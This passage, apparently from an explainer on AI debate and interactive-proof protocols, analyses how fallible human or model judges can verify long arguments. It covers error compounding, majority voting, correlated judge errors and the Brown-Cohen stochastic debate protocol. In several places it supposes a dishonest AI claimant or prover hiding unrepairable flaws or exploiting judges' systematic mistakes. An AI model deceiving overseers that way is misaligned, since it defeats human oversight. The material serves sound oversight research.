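If the claimant is honest, every gate is correct, so a judge who misreads the location checks another correct gate and the claimant still wins. Only an error in the last three bits can make her lose, and the risk of that is at most about 3%. If the claimant has falsified a single gate, however, a judge who misreads the location will check a correct gate and miss the false one. An honest critic therefore loses between about 18% and 21% of the time. False passes are the greater danger in this protocol, unlike in the step-by-step check of a long argument.

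Most of this risk would disappear if a computer followed the critic's pointer and displayed the gate. The judge would then need to read only three bits, and an honest critic would also lose at most about 3% of the time. This works because finding the gate is mechanical. A dishonest debater could still seek out systematic errors in how the judge decides the final step. The remedy also helps less with debates in ordinary language, where the judge must end by forming an opinion about a clause or an inference instead of comparing three bits.

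### Hume's doubts about checking

Mathematicians trust proofs with far more than 100 steps, although they make mistakes. David Hume considered why in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He wrote that people can make mistakes when they apply the rules of mathematics, even though the rules themselves are certain. A long sum consists of additions of two numbers, as in the ledger example. If any one of these additions were certain, all of them would be, and so would the total. But nobody can be certain of a long total, so Hume concluded that even the simplest addition is only very probable, which means that *e*, in the notation used above, is never exactly zero.

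Hume then applied the same doubt to the person doing the checking. Someone who has solved a problem should consider how often she has been wrong before and lower her confidence. But her estimate of her own reliability is also a fallible judgment, so she should allow for error in that too, and then for error in the allowance. Hume argued that each new doubt reduces the original confidence, until after endless repetition none is left.

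He did not think anyone could live with this conclusion, because after the first or second round of doubt the reasoning becomes strained and unnatural and loses its influence on what people believe. He took this as evidence that belief depends more on feeling and custom than on reasoning.

*Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes the philosopher David Stove's verdict that the argument is "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". But Millican (2018) writes in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason* that most scholars who have written about it in recent decades consider it at least partly defensible. Millican accepts the first stage, that people's fallibility makes even their mathematical conclusions uncertain, but rejects the endless regress.

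One reply, which Millican traces to Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century and later to D. G. C. MacNabb, is that reassessing your reliability need not lower your estimate of it. A person who puts her accuracy at 95% may have underestimated it as easily as overestimated it.

Millican's own objection is that reason doesn't require anyone to keep adding rounds of doubt. He imagines someone who has solved 95% of similar equations correctly and will lose $1,000 if his latest solution is wrong. This person should be willing to pay up to $50 for insurance. He could improve on that price by doubting the 95% only if he had new information, such as a record of how accurate his earlier estimates of his own reliability had been. Without it, he has no basis for calculating a different price. Millican suggests that Hume himself came to see the weakness of the argument, which does not appear in his *Enquiry*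 of 1748.

Multiplying the doubts together also underestimates the chance of being right. Suppose that a mathematician's answer has a 95% chance of being right if her estimate of her own reliability is sound, and an 80% chance if it isn't. If she is 90% sure of the estimate, the probability that her answer is right is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80, or 93.5%. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.95 gives only 85.5%, because it leaves out the cases where the estimate is unsound but the answer is right anyway. If every further level of doubt has the same 95% and 80% figures, the probability settles at about 94% instead of approaching zero.

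If *e* is the chance that a judge rejects a correct step, the formula (1 − *e*)ⁿ gives the probability that the judge accepts all *n* steps of a correct argument. If *e* is instead the chance that a step is wrong, the formula gives the probability that the whole argument is free of error. Neither is the probability that the conclusion is true, since a true theorem can have a faulty proof.

### Proofs as networks

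Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, propose another reason why long proofs can be convincing. They begin with the same arithmetic. If each step has a 0.1% chance of error, a proof with more than about 700 steps is more likely than not to contain one. But unlike simple chains, most proofs use the same claims in several places and often reach a result by more than one route.

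Two short, independent chains of reasoning are much safer than one long chain. At an error rate of 1% per step, a chain of 100 steps fails 63% of the time. If two independent chains of 50 steps support the same conclusion, each fails 39% of the time, but both fail only 16% of the time.

Viteri and DeDeo model a reader's beliefs as a network of claims. Her belief in each claim depends on the claims that support it and on those that follow from it, so a result that seems obviously right can increase her confidence in the assumptions behind it. They simulate this with a physics model originally used for magnets, in which each claim tends to take the same state as its neighbours. The simulated reader starts out mildly inclined to believe the proof.

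As the error rate per step falls, confidence in the claims throughout the model's network jumps to near certainty at a certain point instead of rising gradually, because the number of routes between claims grows fast enough to make up for the weakness of each route. Viteri and DeDeo tested this on the structure of 48 proofs written with Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, and on four texts written by people. With a 1% error rate per step, average belief in the final theorem was above 98% for nearly all the Coq proofs. It was 98.9% for the four-colour theorem, whose network has 12,407 claims. At that error rate, a simple chain of the same length would almost certainly contain an error.

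Human-written texts gave more varied results. Belief exceeded 99.9% for Euclid's geometry and Apollonius's work on conics, but reached only 94% for Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and 91% for Spinoza's *Ethics*. Viteri and DeDeo think Wiles's network looks sparser partly because he, like most mathematicians, didn't mention every common result every time he used it.

This is little help to a judge in a step-by-step protocol. Many protocols present an argument as a chain, or as a tree with a limited number of branches at each claim, and the sudden jump in confidence cannot occur in either. A judge who sees only one step also cannot compare it with the rest of the network.

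A more basic limitation, which Viteri and DeDeo acknowledge, is that the model describes how people come to believe proofs, not whether they are right to. An argument with a hidden flaw may lead to many plausible results, and readers may become confident in it for the same reasons they would trust a valid proof. Viteri and DeDeo had no collection of invalid proofs for comparison. Trusting the steps more because the conclusion is believable also resembles belief bias, which can produce false passes.

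### What a complete check of a 15,000-page proof found

A recent project offers more direct evidence about errors in long proofs. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, the mathematical structures that describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that Axiom Math translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced about 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days.

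Most of the problems found in the published arguments were minor, such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions. Axiom also counted 34 "noteworthy deviations" from the published record that its team had to resolve, about one for every 440 pages. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. Cook (2026) says in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they took a different route around the faulty argument.

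Human checkers had therefore missed real errors, as we would expect from the arithmetic for a proof this long. But the classification survived because the errors could be repaired. If we treat a proof as worthless once any step fails, we greatly underestimate the chance that its conclusion is true.

We can't tell from one famous theorem how often this happens. Mathematicians had worked with the classification for decades and would have had many chances to notice an error that made it false. Small errors in newer work can be more serious. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and three have since been retracted because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code.

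Computer checking avoids the build-up of human errors by making the error rate per step extremely small. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that people could in theory check a formal proof by hand, but it has too many steps. To have an even chance of accepting all 43.1 million lines of the classification, a human judge would need to wrongly reject fewer than one correct line in 62 million. People still have some work to do with computer checking. Xena notes that Lean has had a bug that affected its reliability, and recommends further tests before anyone relies on Lean code written by AI.

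The errors in the classification were also honest mistakes by mathematicians trying to prove a true theorem. A dishonest claimant in a debate, unlike them, has a reason to hide flaws that nobody can repair, so the mostly harmless errors in published mathematics are a poor guide to the errors a judge would face there.

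## Can asking again, or asking more people, cure the errors?

If judges err at random and each is right more often than wrong, a majority vote can make errors on a step as rare as needed, and long arguments need only slightly more votes per step than short ones. Voting can't correct a mistake that most judges make. A debate protocol designed for judges whose answers vary has the same limitation, and with its published constants, it could take about 20 million human ratings to settle one disputed step.

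### Voting on a single step

Suppose five judges rule on the same step, and each errs 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least three err. The chance that exactly three err is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%, and the chance that four or five err is below 0.05%. The majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time.

For larger panels, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple upper limit on the chance that the majority is wrong. If *n* independent judges are each right with probability *p*, and *p* is above one half, that chance is at most e^(−2*n*(*p* − ½)²). On average a share *p* of the votes is right, so the majority fails only if the actual share is lower than this by at least *p* − ½. The chance of such a shortfall shrinks exponentially as the panel grows.

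If judges are right 90% of the time and err independently, the chance that a majority of n votes is wrong is at most e^(−0.32n). By the union bound, keeping the error rate on each step below 0.001% guarantees at least a 99% chance of getting all 1,000 steps of an argument right. The formula gives 36 votes per step, but an exact calculation shows that 19 are enough. The number of votes needed depends much more on the judges' accuracy than on the argument's length. By the same formula, an argument of a million steps needs 58 votes per step.

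| Each judge's error rate | Votes per step for 1,000 steps (Hoeffding) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 36 |
| 20% | 64 |
| 30% | 144 |
| 40% | 576 |
| 45% | 2,303 |
| 49% | 57,565 |

Checking all 1,000 steps at a 10% error rate would take 36,000 votes. The halving protocol asks the judge about only one step, so 15 votes on that step would keep the risk below 1% for an argument of any length. The error rate would have to be no higher than 10% on the hardest step a debater could find, not just on average.

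The votes could come from one person who answers the same question several times, provided she doesn't remember her earlier answers. This removes only the errors that vary from one answer to the next. Asking different people also helps with one person's systematic errors. A reviewer who always confuses two legal terms will repeat the mistake every time she sees the clause, but most other reviewers won't make it. Drawing a new judge at random each time turns such personal errors into random ones.

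### The threshold of one half

The case for asking more people goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a larger jury's majority vote is more reliable than a smaller one's, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the jury grows. Aksu restates the theorem with Hoeffding's inequality and shows that the critical value for each voter's chance of being right is one half. At exactly one half, the votes carry no information, and below it, a larger jury is more likely to be wrong than a smaller one.

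If each judge has a 60% chance of misjudging a step, a majority vote among 101 independent judges will be wrong about 98% of the time. Whether voting helps depends on the error rate for the particular question, and a judge with a good average can still be wrong more than half the time on some questions. Most people in the study by Studdiford and Lupyan were wrong about the wagon pushed from inside, so a majority vote among them would have been wrong too. The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* accepted 56% of the wrong answers to difficult medical questions. If every wrong answer had the same 56% chance of acceptance and the clinicians judged independently, a majority of five would accept 61%.

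### Von Neumann's unreliable machines

John von Neumann applied majority voting to computers built from parts that sometimes fail. His *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952, published in 1956) begins with a memory unit that passes a signal back to itself in every cycle. If the unit has a 1% chance of flipping the signal each time, after 100 cycles the signal is right only about 57% of the time, little better than a coin toss.

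His remedy was to run three copies of a machine and take the majority output. If each copy is wrong with probability *η*, independently of the others, at least two are wrong with probability 3*η*² − 2*η*³. This reduces an error rate of 10% to 2.8%, and repeating the process brings any starting rate below one half as close to zero as desired.

That calculation assumes a perfect vote counter. Von Neumann also considered a counter that fails with probability *ε*. The final error rate can never fall below *ε*, because nothing corrects the last counter's mistakes. If *ε* is one sixth or more, repeated voting moves the error rate towards 50%. If *ε* is smaller, the error rate settles slightly above it. With a counter that fails 8% of the time, it settles at a little over 10%. A computer can count a panel's votes almost perfectly, but if one person reads the judges' opinions and writes the verdict,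 her error rate sets a similar lower limit.

The three-copy method can also require very many parts, because each additional step in the longest chain of operations roughly triples the number. For 160 steps, this means about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many parts, which von Neumann compared with the number of electrons in the universe. He therefore proposed *multiplexing*, which needs fewer parts. A bundle of wires carries each signal, and additional components repeatedly restore the majority value across the bundle. For parts that fail 0.5% of the time, he found that bundles of about 20,000 wires would be enough for most purposes. Widening the bundles slightly can make a machine much more reliable. In his example of a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, going from 14,000 wires to 17,500 made the machine about 1,600 times as reliable.

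Von Neumann knew that his design relied heavily on errors being independent. He called it unrealistic to assume that every part always fails at the same rate, regardless of its inputs and history. His design also had to shuffle the wires in each bundle, because otherwise the same errors could return to the same parts and keep repeating. A panel of judges has a similar problem if its members discuss a step before voting or all read the same misleading explanation.

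### When judges share a mistake

Suppose all judges misread the same 2% of questions in the same way, and each independently errs 10% of the time on the rest. The table compares this case with one where all errors are independent.

| Judges | Error per step, independent errors | At least one error in 100 steps | Error per step, 2% of questions misread by all | At least one error in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
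| 1 | 10% | over 99.9% | 11.8% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 58% | 2.8% | 94% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 3% | 2.0% | 87% |
| 19 | 0.0004% | 0.04% | 2.0% | 87% |

If judges share misreadings, the error rate can't fall below 2%, however many of them vote. At that rate, the chance that the panel misjudges at least one of 100 steps is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Going from 11 judges to 19 nearly eliminates errors if judges err independently, but makes almost no difference if they share misreadings.

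Aksu proves a general version of this. He assumes that judges share some factor, such as their training or the wording of the question, and that they err independently once that factor is fixed. As the panel grows, its error rate approaches the probability that the shared factor pushes the judges' accuracy below one half. If the factor makes a question harder but still leaves most judges right, a large enough panel will get it right. Correlation between judges' errors can therefore mean that more judges are needed, or that adding judges can't eliminate the panel's errors.

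The *effective size* of a panel is a common measure of the loss. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *γ*, the average vote of *n* judges varies as much as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*) independent judges. This number never exceeds 1/*γ*. At a correlation of 0.1, a panel of a thousand judges has an effective size of about ten.

The effective size measures how much the vote share varies, but it can be a poor guide to how often the majority is wrong. In the example with a 2% shared misreading, the correlation is about 0.15, so even an unlimited panel has an effective size of 6.6. A majority vote of seven independent judges with the same average accuracy would be wrong 0.5% of the time, while the unlimited panel is wrong 2% of the time.

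### How independent are real judges?

Recent measurements come mostly from language models that stand in for human judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the main set of 1,000 items, the nine models had an effective size of 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The majority was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model, while a simulation of independent judges with the same error patterns predicted 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

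More accurate judges are not necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading models from different companies on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right between 91% and 93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Their majority was right 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% for three independent judges with the same average accuracy.

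Mixing different kinds of judges made the panel more independent but not always more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones. This panel had an effective size of 3.8, compared with 1.4 for the three leading models from different companies. Its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 90% for the six leading models alone and 93.3% for the three.

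People's errors may be more independent than models' errors. Kohli reports corresponding effective sizes of 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators across three sets of items. However, the study took the majority view of 100 annotators as the right answer, so if most people misread an item, their error counted as correct. The human figures therefore leave out the errors that voting cannot cure.

### A debate about probabilities

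People disagree on many of the questions they answer in a debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed noisy human judgement among the challenges that earlier theory had not met, so their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate includes a protocol for a *stochastic oracle*, which may answer the same question differently each time. They suggest thinking of each answer as the opinion of a person chosen at random.

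The debate concerns a procedure of *T* steps, some of which query the oracle. Each step produces one bit (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the last bit is the procedure's output. The oracle's answers vary, so the output does too. The claimant says the procedure outputs 1 at least two thirds of the time, and the critic says it does so less than one third of the time. The protocol does not cover procedures that fall between these figures.

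Each round covers one step:

1. The claimant states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits on which it depends.
2. The debaters toss a weighted coin together. Each side supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part.
3. If the result is no greater than the stated probability, the next bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
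4. The critic either lets the debate continue or aborts it by disputing the stated probability.

Suppose the claimant states 0.75 and the two numbers are 0.62 and 0.81. They add up to 1.43, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.43. This is below 0.75, so the next bit is 1. As long as one side picks its number at random, the result is random and the other side can't influence it. The protocol keeps the numbers secret by requesting them from separate copies of the debaters that cannot communicate with each other.

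If the critic never aborts, the last bit determines the winner. If he aborts, the verifier ignores the rest of the procedure and asks the oracle the disputed question many times. The claimant wins if the share of yes answers is close enough to the probability she stated; otherwise, the critic wins.

In the example of a research review on caffeine and learning, the claimant might leave out a study and state that 75% of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If the critic disputes this, raters look at that one study. The claimant needs about 75% of them to see a clear flaw, so the raters don't all have to agree.

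Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest claimant wins with probability at least 3/5 against any critic if the claim is true, and that a dishonest claimant wins with probability at most 2/5 against an honest critic if it is false. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, a post on a forum for Lean users, explains that the exact chances of success don't matter so long as they exceed one half, because repeating the whole debate and taking the majority result makes them as high as desired. By Hoeffding's inequality, 231 repetitions would be enough for 99% reliability.

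### Why small drifts matter

A dishonest claimant could misstate every probability by too little for anyone to notice. Suppose a procedure outputs 1 only if people say yes to all 1,000 of its steps, and they always do. If the claimant puts every probability at 99.9% instead of 100%, the chance that all the steps pass falls to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Errors of about 1/*T* per step can add up to a large change over *T* steps.

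The theorem therefore applies only to procedures that are not too sensitive to such changes. A procedure is *K-Lipschitz* if changing the oracle's probabilities by at most *δ* on every question changes the probability of the final output by less than *K* × *δ*. With *K* = 2, for example, changing the probability of every answer by up to one percentage point would change the output's probability by less than two points.

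Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the condition with a poll of yes-or-no answers. A small share of wrong answers barely affects the average. But if the question is whether the number of yes answers is odd, one wrong answer reverses the result. They argue that it makes little sense to calculate such a sensitive quantity from human answers, since any practical survey would have small errors.

Many step-by-step arguments are sensitive in this way. If rejecting any one step is enough to reject the conclusion, as in the procedure with 1,000 steps, *K* is about as large as the number of steps. The verifier's work grows with *K*², so the protocol saves effort only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*.

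Voting on each step can reduce the procedure's sensitivity. Suppose that each of the 1,000 steps instead goes to 37 people who are each right 90% of the time, and the majority decides. Even if everyone's accuracy dropped to 85%, the majority would almost certainly be right on every step. For this procedure, *K* is only about 5.

### Twenty million ratings for one step

The protocol sets *d* = 150*K* and has the verifier take *r* = 192 × *d*² × ln 100 samples of the disputed step. For *K* = 1, *d* is 150, so *r* is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million. Because *r* grows with the square of *K*, it is nearly 500 million for *K* = 5.

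The number is so large because the verifier has to measure the share of yes answers very precisely. She rejects the claimant's figure if it differs from the sample's by 1/(4*d*) or more, which is one sixth of a percentage point when *K* = 1. In the caffeine example, the claimant would win only if about 74.8% to 75.2% of raters saw a clear flaw.

These margins protect an honest claimant. Her own estimate is very likely to be within 1/(8*d*) of the true probability. The chance that the verifier's sample is off by more than that is at most 2e^(−*r*/(192*d*²)), which is 2% for the chosen *r*. If both are within 1/(8*d*), they differ by less than 1/(4*d*) and she wins the dispute.

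An honest critic will almost certainly notice a misstatement of 3/(4*d*) or more, and the verifier will then very probably reject it. Smaller misstatements may get through, but the debate then behaves as it would with an oracle whose probabilities are all within 1/*d* of the real ones. By the Lipschitz condition, this changes the final probability by less than *K*/*d*, which is at most 1/150.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not tune the protocol's constants for practical use. They proved only that the number of human judgements grows in proportion to *K*² and does not depend on *T*. A standard polling formula gives about 2 million ratings for the same margin and confidence, a tenth of the published 20 million. Still, the published version would save human effort only for extremely long arguments, because 20 million ratings would be enough for panels of 36 to vote on more than 550,000 steps.

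The debaters must sample even more, because their estimates have to be accurate in every round. For *K* = 1 and a million steps, each honest debater in the proof draws about 80 million samples per step. These are simulated human answers, so they use computing time rather than raters' time. But this assumes that the debaters can predict what share of people would say yes to within about a twelfth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate how well AI systems know human judgement.

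They also formalised the main theorem in Lean, so a computer has checked the proof. The formal version uses different constants, which they advise readers to trust if in doubt, and replaces the debaters' joint coin toss with an outside source of randomness. Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* explains that the Lean proof counts only questions to the oracle, not the debaters' other computing time, and uses a slightly different Lipschitz condition that makes the theorem a little stronger. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that human raters behave like the oracle.

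### Variable answers and wrong answers

The stochastic protocol measures what people would say, and under the theorem their answers count as correct. Suppose one step asks for the capital of Australia, and 60% of raters would say Sydney. An honest claimant must then give Sydney a probability of 60%. If the critic objects, 20 million ratings will confirm that figure and the claimant will win the debate. If the critic doesn't object, the procedure will continue with the wrong city 60% of the time. A claimant who insisted on Canberra, the correct answer, would lose the dispute.

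The theorem helps if people usually answer correctly and the procedure can tolerate their occasional mistakes, for example by asking 37 people about each step and taking the majority answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that they have partly addressed the problem of flawed judges. They leave open the case where the oracle answers some set of questions incorrectly, which calls for protocols that do more than repeat the question.

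The protocol also doesn't show why people disagree. If 75% of raters say that a study has a clear flaw, the study may be a borderline case on which well-informed people differ, or the flaw may be obvious to anyone who knows the statistics, and a quarter of the raters don't. More ratings of the same sort would measure the 75% more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future models of judgement might separate these two kinds of uncertainty.

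## How many checks should a reviewer make who sometimes errs?

A reviewer who sometimes errs should make only as many checks as she needs to keep out false claims, because every extra check gives her another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. For some tasks, no number of checks will let her catch false claims without also rejecting most true ones.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, show how to work out whether a suitable number of checks exists. Their proof accounts for the judge's mistakes instead of treating her answers as correct by definition. An AI system acts as the prover and defends a fixed claim without an opponent. The judge asks it for details and checks them one at a time. An earlier version of the protocol, in Zhang and Sedoc's *Human-LLM Deliberation as an Interactive Zero-knowledge Proof Protocol*, assumed an idealised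 judge and independent rounds.

### Three probabilities

In the running example, an AI system proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The judge first lists everything this claim requires. Each session must fit the times when its speakers and room are available, and overlapping sessions must not share a speaker or a room. In each round, she draws one requirement at random, asks the AI system for the relevant records, and compares them with the originals. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the check on those two sessions should fail.

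The model has three probabilities:

- *q* is the highest chance that a correctly executed check passes a false claim. If the list has 20 requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, a random draw finds a broken one at least 5% of the time, so *q* is 0.95.
- *c* is the lowest chance that the judge executes a check correctly.
- *a* is the lowest chance that an honest prover answers adequately, meaning truthfully and with enough detail for a correct check to pass.

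In the schedule example, *q* doesn't depend on the prover's honesty, because the judge compares the prover's answers with fixed records. The prover can't write anything that changes the overlap between Lee's two sessions.

### How passed checks add up

A check is certain to stop a false claim if it would expose the problem when done correctly and the judge does it correctly. The chance of this is at least *c*(1 − *q*). A false claim therefore passes with probability at most

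*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

This formula assumes the worst case, in which every check the judge gets wrong lets the false claim through. With *q* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.98, *q̄* is 1 − 0.98 × 0.05, or 0.951.

The judge keeps a running *evidence value*, which starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/*q̄*, or about 1.05 in this case. She accepts the claim once the evidence value reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. For *δ* = 5%, this threshold is 20. She rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, or if she runs out of rounds before reaching the threshold.

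The proof that this works resembles an argument about gambling. A gambler starts with £1 and stakes all her money on every check. A pass multiplies her money by 1/*q̄*, and a failure leaves her with nothing. If the claim is false, she wins each bet with probability at most *q̄*, so on average a bet doesn't increase her money. If she stops once she has £20, the average amount she leaves with still can't exceed £1, so she reaches £20 at most one time in 20.

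This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain that it limits the chance that the gambler *ever* reaches her target. The judge can therefore decide after each check whether to go on, based on the evidence so far, without increasing the risk. The limit also holds if the prover adapts its answers to everything that has happened so far.

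Repeatedly checking other kinds of score can be dangerous. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) considers AI systems that revise their work until a checker gives it a high enough score. Even if each attempt has only a tiny chance of getting a misleadingly high score, the risk adds up over many attempts. The paper controls this risk with the same kind of betting argument. *E-valuator* (2025) uses a related test to judge whether an AI agent's work is heading for a correct result. Both methods use labelled or reference data to learn how much to trust a score, while Zhang and colleagues derive *q* from the structure of the task.

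### Why more checking can hurt

A true claim passes a check whenever the prover answers adequately and the judge executes the check correctly. This has probability at least *a* × *c*, whatever happened in earlier rounds. If the judge needs *K* passes to reach the threshold, she accepts a true claim with probability at least

(*a*₁*c*₁) × (*a*₂*c*₂) × … × (*a*ₖ*c*ₖ).

The probabilities have subscripts because they may change from round to round, for instance as the judge gets tired. The errors need not be independent, as long as each bound holds whatever happened in earlier rounds.

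Each extra factor makes this product smaller or leaves it unchanged. In the idealised account in *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), longer reviews reduce both kinds of error exponentially. With a fallible judge, longer reviews reduce false passes but make false rejections more likely.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a review of at most 14 rounds. A correct check passes a false claim 20% of the time, and the prover always answers adequately. The judge executes the first check correctly 98.5% of the time, and her reliability falls by 0.1 percentage points each round. She wants to accept no more than 10% of false claims and at least 80% of true ones. Their formulas give these guarantees:

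| Number of checks | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least | Meets both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 98.5% | No |
| 2 | 4.5% | 96.9% | Yes |
| 5 | 0.04% | 91.8% | Yes |
| 11 | 0.000005% | 80.1% | Yes |
| 12 | 0.000001% | 78.0% | No |

Any number of checks from 2 to 11 meets both targets. Checking more than twice would further reduce a risk that is already low enough, but it would also reject more true claims. The protocol therefore accepts as soon as the evidence reaches the threshold, here after two passes.

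The calculation assumes that an extra check doesn't make the earlier ones less reliable. But if the judge's total effort is fixed, a longer review leaves less effort for each check. In a second example with the same targets, Zhang and colleagues divide the effort equally and make each check less reliable when it gets less effort. With 20 units of effort, reviews of two to four rounds are workable, and with 180 units, reviews of two to ten rounds are.

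Factory inspectors face a similar choice. *Optimal Numbers of Repeat Inspections with Decreasing Detection Probability* (Kim and Bai, 1985) considers an inspector who becomes less likely to spot a defect with each repeat inspection and stops when the expected benefit of another no longer justifies its cost. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, an extra check can be harmful even if it costs nothing.

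### A schedule with 20 requirements

In the schedule example, the guarantee for true claims can quickly become useless. Zhang and colleagues do not work out a schedule with 20 requirements, but their formulas apply to one. Suppose that the judge executes 98% of checks correctly, the prover always answers adequately, and *δ* is 5%. Each pass multiplies the evidence by 1/0.951. The evidence value is 19.4 after 59 passes and 20.4 after 60, so the judge needs 60 passes. The guaranteed probability that a true claim survives all of them is only 0.98⁶⁰, or about 0.30.

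The guarantee is a minimum because it assumes that any mistake about a conflict-free schedule leads to rejection. If the judge missed 2% of the conflicts she checked but wrongly rejected only 0.2% of correct entries, she would accept a true claim roughly 89% of the time. The model uses the same *c* for false and true claims, so it can't account for a lenient judge being less likely to reject correct entries.

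The 5% limit applies to the share of schedules with conflicts that the judge accepts, so an evidence value of 20 doesn't mean that an accepted schedule is 95% likely to be free of conflicts. Suppose only one schedule in ten is conflict-free. If the judge accepts 30% of those and 5% of the rest, about 60% of the schedules she accepts will have a conflict.

Zhang and colleagues work out an even harder case, in which the schedule has ten sessions and 100 requirements and the judge executes 90% of checks correctly. She spends most rounds following up anything suspicious in the conversation, and makes a random check only 20% of the time. The follow-up questions might find a conflict quickly, but this isn't guaranteed, so the calculation includes only the chance of a random check. She would need 1,663 passes, and the guaranteed chance that a true claim survives them is about 8 × 10⁻⁷⁷. Making every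 check random reduces the number to 332, still far more than the 20 rounds she has.

### Forgiving a failed check

Much of the damage comes from rejecting a claim after a single failure. In the gambling comparison, such a judge bets all her money on every check. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and advise against it, because once the evidence falls to zero, no later result can raise it.

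*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes a more lenient method, which compares how likely each result would be under two competing hypotheses. Zhang and colleagues don't apply it to their schedule, but we can do so for 20 requirements. A check passes 98% of the time if the claim is true and at most 95.1% of the time if it is false. Each pass therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio in favor of the claim by 0.98/0.951, or about 1.03, and each failure multiplies it by 0.02/0.049, or about 0.41. One failure cancels about 30 passes but doesn't end the review.

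The judge can still accept at 20 without exceeding the 5% limit. If a false claim fails 4.9% of checks, the average multiplier is 0.951 × (0.98/0.951) + 0.049 × (0.02/0.049) = 1. If it fails more often, the average is below 1, so the gambling argument applies as before.

For a true claim that fails 2% of checks, the natural logarithm of the evidence rises by an average of 0.0115 per check. It has to reach ln 20, about 3.0, so the judge needs roughly 260 checks on average. Even if no check fails, she needs 100 passes instead of 60, because each pass now adds less evidence. If she continues for as long as necessary, she will eventually accept every true claim.

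Wald's test also has a lower limit, and the judge rejects the claim if the evidence falls to it, as Lauritzen (2004) explains in *More on the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*. With a limit of 1/20, she will reject at most 5% of true claims. She then makes about 240 checks on average for a true claim and 200 for a false one.

### Going through the whole list

With 260 random checks, the judge would look at each of the 20 requirements 13 times on average. She would do better to go through the list once. If the schedule has a conflict, she is certain to check it and will miss it at most 2% of the time. If there is no conflict, she accepts the schedule with probability at least 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. These 20 checks give better guarantees than the 60 random ones for both true and false claims.

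If her errors are independent, she could also check every requirement three times and take the majority result, for a total of 60 checks. She would then accept a true claim at least 97.7% of the time and a false one at most 0.12% of the time. Zhang and colleagues mention that an exhaustive check would settle the claim if nobody made errors, but they leave open the analysis of a fallible judge's errors.

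Random checks do badly here because a false schedule may break only one requirement. Even a judge who never errs must check 19 of the 20 requirements to have a 95% chance of finding the broken one. If she picks a requirement at random for each check, she will repeat some, so she needs about three times as many checks as there are requirements to have the same chance.

The answer changes if a false claim would fail a large share of the possible checks. In the table below, the judge performs 98% of checks correctly, *δ* is 5%, and one failed check leads to rejection.

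| Share of possible checks that a false claim fails | Passes needed | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 305 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 20 | 60 | 30% |
| 1 in 5 | 14 | 75% |
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 90% |

### When splitting a check helps

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the case in the last row with matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and an AI system claims that multiplying matrix *A* by matrix *B* gives matrix *C*. The judge can multiply *A* by *B* herself, or she can use a quick test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977:

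1. She draws a random list *t* of zeros and ones, with one number for each column.
2. She multiplies *B* by *t*, and then *A* by the result.
3. She multiplies *C* by *t* and checks whether the two answers match.

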